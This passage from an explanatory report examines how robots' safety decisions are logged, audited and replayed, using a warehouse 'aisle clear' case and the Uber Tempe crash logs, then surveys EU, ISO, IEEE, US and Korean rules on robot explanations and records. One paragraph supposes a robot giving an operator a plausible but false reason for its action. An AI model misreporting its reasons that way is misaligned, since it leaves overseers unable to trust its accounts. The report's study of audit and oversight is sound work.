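The worker stepped in, found the aisle empty and fetched her box. A reviewer who opens image 90417 also sees an empty aisle, so the description matches the evidence. The reviewer then compares the times and finds that the image was 40 seconds old when the robot gave permission. A forklift moving at two metres per second could have covered 80 metres in that time, so the image could not show that the aisle was safe to enter at 03:27:50.

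She also notices that the robot's own check had passed the image as less than two seconds old. The check measured age from the image's arrival at the planner, which left out the 39 seconds the image had spent in a queue. She would have missed this fault if the record gave only the arrival time. Even if no accident has happened, she can find the fault, search every "clear" message for the same gap, and see whether the delays began with a particular software version.

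*Open, Reproducible and Trustworthy Robot-Based Experiments with Virtual Labs* (2025) describes a framework that logs which vision methods a robot tried, in what order, and the low confidence that made it switch methods. Such a log would help a reviewer work out why a robot mistook a crouching man for boxes.

The record should include human decisions too. In the robotic chemistry laboratory of *La Agente Óptima* (2026), the AI system proposes an experiment but can't observe the bench, so a named person has to certify that the equipment is set up correctly. The laboratory records the machine's decisions as fully as people's. For example, when the software concludes that an experiment has failed, it logs the type of fault and how often that fault has happened before.

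A complete record can still describe bad evidence. TRACE, the framework in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots*, measures how many of the factors behind a decision have a documented link to a sensor reading, whether the log has gaps, and whether it includes the action, the alternatives and the reason. The aisle entry would score perfectly on all three measures because it links to a real image, even though that image is too old.

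TRACE scored between 98% and 99% on each measure over 500 simulated warehouse decisions. These scores depend heavily on how often the simulation was set to corrupt links or cut off reasons. The 98.1% score also seems to be wrong, since the paper reports that 23 of the 500 decisions could not be fully reconstructed, which would make it 95.4%. Nobody has yet tested whether accident investigators find the records useful.

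### Replaying the decision

A record shows which image the robot cited, but not whether the image affected the message. An engineer can test this by rerunning the same software version on the stored observations, changing one thing at a time.

| Change to the recording | What a sound robot should do | What another result may mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | Report "clear" again | The software is partly random, or the record lacks something it used |
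| Remove the cited image | Report that it can't see the aisle | It used another source, or it wasn't looking |
| Add a forklift to the image | Tell the worker to wait | It can't detect the forklift, or it ignores the image |
| Change the colour of the racks | Report "clear" again | It relies on an irrelevant detail |
| Make the image 40 seconds old | Ask for a new image | It doesn't measure age correctly |

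The engineer has to run the unchanged version first. If the software gives different answers to identical input, the engineer needs many runs of each version to tell a real effect from random variation.

Removing one source of evidence can give a misleading result when the robot has several. If the camera and the laser both show an empty aisle, the robot may still report "clear" without the camera image, even though it normally uses both. The engineer should therefore remove each source separately and then together.

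An engineer can also make the opposite mistake and conclude that a robot uses an image's contents when it does not. If the robot has a rule that stops it whenever an image is missing, removing the image will change its output, but this shows only that the robot needs some image. Adding a forklift to the image is a better test of whether the robot uses the contents, provided the edited picture looks realistic. Engineers could avoid unrealistic edits by parking a real forklift in the aisle and recording new images.

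Replay works best for a single message. If the altered evidence makes the robot turn left instead of right, the next recorded image no longer matches the robot's position. From then on, the engineer needs a simulator to generate what the robot would have seen.

### The ethical black box

In 2017, the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. They called it an ethical black box because they considered it irresponsible to deploy robots without one. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes the box as a way for investigators to find out why a robot made a wrong decision, but leaves open what to record, how often, and how to protect privacy.

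Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) answered some of these questions in a draft standard, presented in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*. The recorder stores sensor readings, commands to the motors, the positions the motors reached, and the robot's decisions. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't interfere with the robot's behaviour. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) notes that flight recorders also overwrite their oldest data and typically keep 17 to 25 hours, while a car's recorder may keep as little as 30 seconds.

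The data specified in the draft would not be enough to find the fault in the aisle. The draft suggests saving motor and short-range sensor data every two seconds and a camera image every ten seconds or less often, regardless of when the robot makes decisions, so the image behind "The aisle is clear" might never be saved. Recording a decision and its reason is optional, and a robot that logs the decision may still leave the reason blank. The draft does include the robot's clock time alongside the recorder's in case they differ, which a reviewer would need to measure the age of an image.

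Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, tried out the idea with volunteers. One wore a powered exoskeleton and acted out an accident. Others interviewed the wearer and the witnesses and compared their accounts with the black box data to establish what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again. The exercise was a way to develop such investigations, and it provides little evidence of how well a recorder would work after a real accident.

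More recent recorders have the same aim but different names. *Traceable World State* (Li, 2026) presents software that stores each of a robot's beliefs with a confidence value and, where available, a link to the observation that supports it. The software numbers every change to these beliefs, so an engineer can reconstruct what the robot believed when it made a decision. This replay is more limited than rerunning the robot's vision software. For example, it can show that the robot believed the aisle was clear because of image 90417, but not whether it would have believed the same without that image.

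Li's software also makes it harder to alter the log unnoticed. It calculates a hash for each record, which is a short code that changes if anything in the record changes. If $u_i$ is the new information in record $i$ and $h_{i-1}$ is the previous record's hash, then, leaving out the format version, the new hash is

$$h_i = \text{SHA256}(i,\; h_{i-1},\; u_i)$$

Each hash depends on the one before, so changing the age of the image from 40 seconds to one second would break the chain from that record onwards. The draft standard for the ethical black box has only a simple checksum for each record, which detects accidental damage but not careful forgery.

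Li tested the chain on logs from 103 simulated runs of a humanoid robot, altering, deleting, swapping or duplicating records. The software detected all 412 changes, while a program that only checked whether the file was readable detected none. The hashes and other additions made the log 1.72% larger than a plain one. However, a log of 500 records took 52 seconds to build because the software rechecked the whole log before adding each record, so it couldn't keep up with ten decisions a second. A different design could avoid most of this rechecking.

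A person who controls the whole log can still rewrite it and calculate a new chain. They could also cut off the last few minutes, and the remaining chain would look intact. To prevent this, the warehouse could regularly send the latest hash to an insurer or another outside party. Even then, the hash proves only that nobody has changed the record since it was sent, not that the entries were true.

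### What the logs showed after the Uber crash

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was night, she was not at a crosswalk, and the operator in the driver's seat did not react in time. These facts could suggest, but do not establish, that the car failed to detect her in the dark.

The NTSB, the US government board that investigates transport accidents, used the car's records to reconstruct what its software had made of her.

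| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
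| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The car had detected her in plenty of time. But whenever its software changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it never identified her steady movement across the road. The software also was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and it never classified her as a pedestrian.

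When the software recognised the danger, it delayed braking for one second, as Uber had programmed it to do to prevent sudden stops for false alarms. By then it could not avoid hitting her within its braking limits, so it planned only a gradual slowdown and sounded an alert. In the terms used for the warehouse robot, the car misread its evidence, and then a separate design choice kept it from braking hard, so better cameras alone would not have fixed either problem.

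The logs explained only part of the crash. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. The video also needed interpretation, because the forward-facing camera's recording doesn't show the woman who was hit until about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at the same hour found that people could see much further than the video shows.

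As part of the investigation, Uber also replayed the crash data through software from September 2018, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. This version kept an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it and no longer delayed braking. Uber reported that it would have recognised the pedestrian about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and started braking more than four seconds before impact.

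This result is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a test that changes one thing at a time would give. The new version contained other changes, so the result doesn't show which of them made the difference. Uber ran the test on its own software, and its engineers already knew about the crash. A stricter test would also have used recordings of other people crossing in unexpected places.

### Storage, privacy and secrecy

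Recording every decision a robot makes takes a lot of storage. The TRACE paper estimates 2 to 5 kilobytes per decision, or 1.7 to 4.2 gigabytes per robot per day at ten decisions a second. If a fleet of 100,000 robots kept its records for six months, the period the paper takes from EU law, it would need more than 30 petabytes (30 million gigabytes) at the low estimate and about 76 petabytes at the high one. The paper projects that compression could reduce this to between 2 and 5 petabytes, but nobody has tested this at scale.

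The estimate appears to leave out camera images, which would not fit in records that small. In the draft standard's example, a single image takes about 307 kilobytes. Saving one with every decision would take about 265 gigabytes per robot per day, compared with 2.7 gigabytes for one every ten seconds. Saving only the images behind outputs that people act on would take less storage. If the warehouse robot gives permission to enter an aisle 500 times a day, the cited images would take about 150 megabytes.

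To save space, TRACE proposes keeping full detail for 24 hours, then only for flagged decisions, with summaries of the rest. This would work for accidents and near misses. But nothing would flag the 40-second-old image, because the robot's own check passed it and the aisle was empty, so the reviewer would have to look within a day. Keeping a random sample of ordinary decisions in full would give her a better chance of finding such faults later.

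Workers have reason to dislike these records. A camera faced the Uber operator for the whole trip, so her actions are known in detail. The NTSB calculated that she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards where she had put her phone. The recordings also reflected badly on Uber, which could have used them to check on its operators but rarely did. A warehouse robot's cameras would also film people who don't operate it, and a manager could use the images to see who takes long breaks.

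Blurring faces and bodies would protect people's privacy but could destroy evidence. If the robot mistook a crouching man for boxes, an engineer who replays the decision with a blurred image may not reproduce the mistake. It may be better to store images separately from the log, as Li's design allows, restrict who can open them, and delete them on a fixed schedule. The log would still show which image the robot relied on and how old it was, but nobody could replay the decision after the image was deleted.

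Companies also want to protect their software. TRACE argues that an outside auditor could compare logged decisions with the safety rules without seeing the model's weights or training data. That would be enough to find the old image, but for replay tests somebody has to run the software. In the Tempe investigation, the NTSB depended on Uber for the data, the playback and the later simulation. A manufacturer could keep its software secret and still allow a more independent test if the auditor chose the recordings and the changes, kept them confidential until the day of the test, and watched the company run them.

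## What must a robot tell people and record under law and standards?

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will require some robots to tell their operators what they are about to do and why. It doesn't explicitly require the reason a robot gives to be the real one. The regulation will also require some robots to keep data on their safety decisions for a year. Manufacturers have to meet these requirements before they can sell a machine in the EU.

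The regulation replaces a 2006 directive. In the regulation's recitals, the European Union explains that newer machines can learn new actions, depend less on human operators and increasingly work in unstructured places such as construction sites. The European Commission found in a 2020 report that the directive had gaps for such machines.

The regulation covers robot arms, warehouse robots and factory humanoids. It excludes road vehicles that need EU type approval, so robotaxis follow vehicle law instead. It also excludes many household appliances and machines built for temporary research use in laboratories. The safety requirements in Annex III are mandatory, but most apply only where a machine has the hazard in question. If the state of the art doesn't allow a manufacturer to meet a requirement fully, the manufacturer has to come as close as possible.

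### A duty to give reasons

Point 1.1.6 of Annex III, on ergonomics, requires manufacturers to minimise operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress, taking into account principles such as giving people enough room to move. The last principle covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can work at varying levels of autonomy. Where relevant, such a machine should respond to people appropriately, in words or through gestures and movement, and communicate its planned actions, such as "what it is going to do and why", in a way they can understand.

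This requirement covers only planned actions, so an operator has no clear right to ask a robot afterwards why it stopped. The robot also has to inform only operators, whom the regulation defines as people who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move the machine. It does not have to inform the warehouse worker who wants to fetch a box, because she is an "exposed person", the regulation's term for anyone in a machine's danger zone.

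Exposed persons mostly get other kinds of protection. Manufacturers must first remove hazards, then guard against those that remain, and only then inform users about the risks left over. They therefore can't leave a robot dangerous and have it explain the danger instead. Some machines must also give a warning sound or light before they start, but for mobile machines this applies only to reversing.

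A robot can give an operator a reason that is easy to understand but false, such as citing its camera when it relied on the night's schedule. If the false reason could lead someone into danger, it would probably breach point 1.2.1, which requires that errors in the control system's logic not lead to hazardous situations. A false reason that endangers nobody for now is much harder to bring under any requirement.

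It is also unclear which robots have "self-evolving" behaviour. On a narrow reading, only robots that keep learning after they are sold would count. The duty would not cover a vision-language-action model that its developer trains once and freezes, although the reasons for its actions are among the hardest to check. A broader reading would include any behaviour learned from data. The rule-based safety controller by Xu and colleagues would probably be exempt on either reading, even though it can explain its stops more faithfully than most robots.

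The Commission is preparing a legally non-binding guide to the regulation, but progress on the parts about AI has been slow. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) mentions a "wide variety of positions" on AI-powered safety functions. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a page by a company that sells compliance software, reports that the Commission released four provisional chapters after its expert group approved them on 5 November 2026. The texts on AI safety functions and autonomous mobile machines were still unfinished.

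### What a robot has to record

Point 1.2.1 requires two kinds of record, which differ in what they cover and how long they last.

| | Software changes | Safety decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Which machines | All machines with the relevant software | Machines with self-evolving behaviour or logic and varying levels of autonomy |
| What the record contains | Data about interventions, and the versions of safety software uploaded after the machine is sold or first used | Data on how software-based safety systems make their decisions |
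| How long | Five years after the upload | One year after the machine collects the data |
| Who can ask for it | A national authority with a reasoned request | A national authority with a reasoned request |

The regulation provides for both records "exclusively" so that manufacturers can show an authority that the machine meets Annex III. It does not give workers, their employers or their unions access to these records. A warehouse that wants to investigate near misses will need access through its contract with the manufacturer, or a robot that also keeps other logs.

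The second record seems to be the audit record that would reveal that a camera image was 40 seconds old, but the regulation doesn't list what the record must contain. A manufacturer could argue that "aisle clear, permission given" counts as data on the decision, and leave out the image and the time the camera took it. The provisional guide may not help, because its chapter on control systems covers the software log but not the record of safety decisions.

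The one-year period may also conflict with TRACE's plan to save storage by reducing most decisions to summaries after a day. That depends on whether authorities read the requirement as allowing summaries for the remaining 364 days. Based on the TRACE paper's estimate, keeping every decision for a year would take about 0.6 to 1.5 terabytes per robot, excluding camera images. The regulation covers only safety decisions, so the storage required should be lower.

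Point 1.1.9 also contributes to the audit record by requiring that a machine be able to identify, at any time, the software it needs for safe operation. The machine must also collect evidence when somebody changes its software or settings, legitimately or not. An investigator should therefore be able to find out whether a fault began with a particular software version.

A record of a new version doesn't mean that anybody has tested it again. The regulation requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but it defines the term narrowly. The manufacturer must not have planned the change, and the change must create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or new measures to keep the machine stable or strong. An update that makes a robot slightly worse at spotting forklifts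 might not qualify. Moving the warehouse's loading point wouldn't, because it leaves the machine unchanged. In their original risk assessment, however, manufacturers must consider the software updates they foresee.

If an authority makes a reasoned request, a manufacturer must provide the source code or programming logic of safety-related software. This is less useful for a neural network, whose behaviour depends on numbers it learned in training. The regulation defines source code as software in a form that people can understand, and those numbers don't fit that definition. The manufacturer of a machine whose safety depends on sensor data must also describe, where appropriate, the system's capabilities and limits and how it tested them. That description would be a good place to report how the robot performs with its camera covered, although the regulation doesn't require such a test.

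### What a remote supervisor has to see

Point 3.2.4 comes closest to requiring a robot to give accurate information while it works. It covers autonomous mobile machines, which can move and carry out their safety functions without constant operator involvement. Where relevant, such a machine needs a supervisory function that lets a person receive information from it remotely.

That information must give the supervisor a "complete and accurate view" of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning in its travel and working area. It must also alert the supervisor to dangerous or unforeseen situations that need intervention. The supervisor can only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. These actions are possible only if the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through a device, and the machine's protective devices are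 working.

The machine can't operate if the supervisory function is inactive. The regulation defines this function as "non permanent" surveillance, so nobody has to watch the machine all the time. The control system must also carry out the safety functions by itself, even when the supervisor gives an order.

For the robot at the aisle, the more sensible reading is that the view on the screen should at least mark the part of the aisle that the robot hasn't seen. It is hard to judge whether a robot is safely positioned without knowing what is near it, and a screen could show the robot's position, speed and route completely and accurately without showing the forklift behind the pallet.

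The requirement serves the supervisor, who may be in another building. It doesn't mention reasons. The worker at the aisle has no such right to a complete and accurate view, although she is the one who steps in.

### How machinery moved within the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets additional requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. In machinery, these are broadly systems that act as a safety component or are themselves the machine. Annex I of the Act lists product laws in two sections. Products covered by a Section A law must meet the AI Act's requirements directly, as well as that law's own. For Section B laws, the EU writes corresponding requirements into the product law instead.

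The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. As a result, only the AI Act's classification rule and a few other provisions still apply directly to high-risk systems in machinery. The Commission must add requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers from the Parliament and the Council, either of which can block them. These delegated acts must reflect the AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems and its articles on quality management, log storage, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents.

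| AI Act duty that no longer applies directly | Must the delegated acts reflect it? |
|---|---|
| The system logs events automatically (Article 12) | Yes |
| Its provider gives users enough information to interpret its output (Article 13) | Yes |
| People can oversee it, understand its limits and stop it (Article 14) | Yes |
| It reaches an appropriate level of accuracy, which its instructions state (Article 15) | Yes |
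| Its provider keeps the logs under its control for at least six months (Article 19) | Yes |
| An employer that uses it assigns competent overseers, keeps logs and informs workers (Article 26) | No |

The article on human oversight requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, a form of overtrust in which people tend to rely too much on a machine's output. The Machinery Regulation has no equivalent requirement yet.

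The delegated acts must apply by 2 August 2028, just over 18 months after the Machinery Regulation itself. The gap is only partly due to machinery's removal from Section A, because the same law also postponed the AI Act's requirements for products still in Section A to that date. Those products will come under the AI Act then whatever the Commission does, but machinery won't if the delegated acts are late, because it is no longer in Section A.

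Until standards for AI in machinery exist, manufacturers can use the AI Act's official standards to show that they meet the corresponding machinery requirements. This may not help them soon, because late standards were one reason for the postponement.

The 2026 law narrows the meaning of "safety component" by tying a safety function to the provider's intended purpose, and its recitals exclude systems that only assist users or add convenience. The warehouse robot's manufacturer might therefore describe the message "The aisle is clear, you can step in" as a convenience. That argument looks weak, because the definition also includes components whose failure endangers people, and a false "clear" message would plainly endanger anyone who relied on it.

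The other boundary is how the warehouse uses the robot's data. The AI Act separately lists some uses of AI in employment as high-risk, including monitoring workers' performance, and the move doesn't affect these. If a manager used AI to check the robot's camera images for workers who take long breaks, the Act's requirements would apply directly from 2 December 2027.

### Was the move a good idea?

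The main argument for the move is that it avoids duplicate work. EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, says a manufacturer shouldn't have to put a safety component through an assessment under the AI Act and then the complete machine through another. This matters in a sector where, by the EU's figure, about 98% of companies are small or medium-sized. EUROGIP adds that the delegated acts have to bring back the requirements for high-risk AI. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) likewise expects the new rules to cover risk management, data, technical documentation and incident reporting.

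A single set of rules could also improve explanations. The AI Act's transparency article mainly covers what a provider tells the organisation that uses the system, often in the instructions. The Machinery Regulation already requires some machines to communicate their planned actions to their operators. If the Commission combines the two well, operators could get reasons for a robot's actions while they work, along with figures on its accuracy.

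The recitals of the 2026 law give only limited support to the argument about duplication, though. One justifies the move partly by saying that the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act "might" overlap. Another states that the AI Act complements product laws without duplicating them, and lists ways for companies to combine the two sets of checks. For laws that stay in Section A, the European Union chose a milder solution, which lets the Commission switch off individual AI Act requirements where the product law protects people equally well. The recitals cite the specific nature of machinery and the need for simpler rules, but they don't explain why this solution wouldn't have worked for machinery.

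A more practical objection is that some employers' duties are lost. The Machinery Regulation is addressed to companies that make and sell machines, so it is poorly suited to setting rules for the warehouse that uses them. General workplace-safety law still obliges employers to inform and train their staff, but the list that the Commission must reflect omits the specific duties to assign competent overseers and keep the system's logs.

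The new requirements also have to be "health and safety requirements", while the AI Act protects fundamental rights as well. A rule that helps people avoid injury therefore fits into Annex III more easily than one that lets them challenge what a robot recorded about them. The AI Act's own right to an explanation wouldn't have filled this gap, because it covers only certain decisions based on separately listed uses of AI, such as those in employment.

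The move seems defensible if the delegated acts are thorough and arrive on time, but nobody can judge that until the Commission publishes them.

### When somebody gets hurt

An injured worker's best way to get a robot's records will often be to claim compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2853) applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. The injured person must still prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but two rules make this easier.

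If a claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose its relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand, which would help when the evidence is a robot's log.

The directive also lets courts presume a defect in any of these situations:

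- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal or foreseeable use.

If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided the claimant shows they are likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

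These rules give the Machinery Regulation more force. If the robot should have recorded its safety decisions and didn't, a court might presume that it was defective, although the manufacturer could reply that the logging requirement isn't meant to prevent collisions with forklifts. Courts will also have to decide whether they can order disclosure of data that the Machinery Regulation reserves "exclusively" for authorities. A manufacturer could argue from that word that they can't, although this would be an odd result, because the data is the best evidence of what the robot did.

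The time limits don't match either. Suppose a manufacturer uploads new safety software on 1 March 2027, and on 1 June a forklift hits a worker who has just heard "clear". She normally has three years to sue from the day she knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The manufacturer can delete the decision data after one year but has to keep the software log until March 2032. In 2029, the manufacturer could still show which version the robot ran but might no longer have the data that shows how old the image was, so her lawyer should ask for that data in the first year.

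### What the standards add

Laws set general requirements, and manufacturers usually rely on technical standards to meet them. Once the EU has listed a standard in its Official Journal, a manufacturer that follows it can presume that its machine meets the EU requirements the standard covers.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, doesn't require a robot to explain itself. It has one part for the robot and another for the complete installation. It specifies in more detail than before what the robot's safety functions must do and how reliable they must be, and it includes earlier guidance on robots that share a space with people, including limits on the force and pressure of contact. It treats collaboration as a property of the application rather than the robot, because an arm that is safe carrying a sponge may not be safe carrying a knife. The warehouse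 robot would more likely come under ISO 3691-4, which covers driverless industrial trucks.

Cutting the power makes most machines safer, but a humanoid or other robot that balances actively may fall on the person beside it, so it needs a different approach. The Machinery Regulation requires a normal stop to cut the power to the moving parts, but allows a machine to keep the power on if its operation requires this and it monitors the stop. ISO is preparing a standard for such robots, ISO 25785-1. Until ISO publishes it, manufacturers have to rely more on their own risk assessments.

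IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard that the engineering association IEEE published in 2022, deals directly with transparency. It sets levels from 0 to 5 for different groups, including users, bystanders, safety certifiers and accident investigators. At one level for users, a person can ask the system why it just did something. At a higher level, they can ask what it would do in a given situation, much as workers can with the system by Xu and colleagues.

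The standard's definition of transparency is stricter than the wording in the Machinery Regulation. It requires information to be honest, relevant to the causes of the system's behaviour, and meaningful to the person who receives it, which comes close to requiring a faithful explanation. But the standard is voluntary, and manufacturers that follow it can choose which level to aim for.

### The United States and South Korea

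The United States has no general federal law that requires robots to explain themselves. The federal workplace-safety agency, OSHA, has no standard specifically for robots and relies on general rules, including employers' duty to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards. The national robot safety standard, R15.06, follows ISO 10218 and is voluntary unless a contract or another rule requires it. Companies that operate self-driving cars must report certain crashes to the federal road-safety agency, but the government does not routinely receive evidence from uneventful trips.

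South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies that provide "high-impact" AI to be able to explain its results and the main criteria behind them, as far as this is technically feasible. They must also arrange human oversight and keep records of their safety measures. The Act's high-impact areas include transport and medical devices, but it doesn't plainly cover an ordinary warehouse robot. The phrase "technically feasible" could also exempt the models whose results are hardest to explain.

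### Must the evidence behind a correct output be sound?

None of these laws or standards states this as a general requirement. An accuracy requirement alone wouldn't ensure it, because a robot could always report "clear" without looking and its manufacturer could still truthfully put a high accuracy figure in the instructions.

The Machinery Regulation comes closest, because it deals with hazards before anybody gets hurt. When the warehouse robot gave permission based on an old image of an aisle that happened to be empty, the worker suffered no damage and so has no claim for compensation. But if the message counts as part of the control system, the robot's error in measuring the image's age arguably breached point 1.2.1, even though the message was correct that night. An authority would still have to request the records within a year, and it has little reason to after an uneventful shift.

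| Instrument | Accuracy | Explanation | Records | Must the evidence behind a correct output be sound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Logic errors must not create hazards; remote supervisors need a complete and accurate view | Some machines must tell operators their plans and reasons, where relevant | Safety decisions for one year; software versions for five | Indirectly, if unsound evidence could create a hazard |
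| AI Act requirements that the delegated acts must reflect | An appropriate level, stated in the instructions | Users must be able to interpret the output | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | Not expressly |
| Product Liability Directive | The product must not be defective | None during use; courts can order understandable evidence | No duty to create them, but a duty to disclose relevant ones | No, because a claim needs damage |
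| ISO 10218:2025 | Safety functions must be reliable enough | No reasons required | Technical documentation, but no record of reasons | Only as far as safety functions depend on it |
| ISO 25785-1 | In preparation | In preparation | In preparation | Not yet known |
| IEEE 7001 (voluntary) | Information must be honest | Depends on the level chosen | Depends on the level chosen | No, though explanations must relate to causes |
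| United States, federal rules | General safety duties | No general duty | Reports of certain injuries and crashes | No |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Risk management for high-impact AI | Main criteria, as far as technically feasible | Documents on safety measures | Not expressly |
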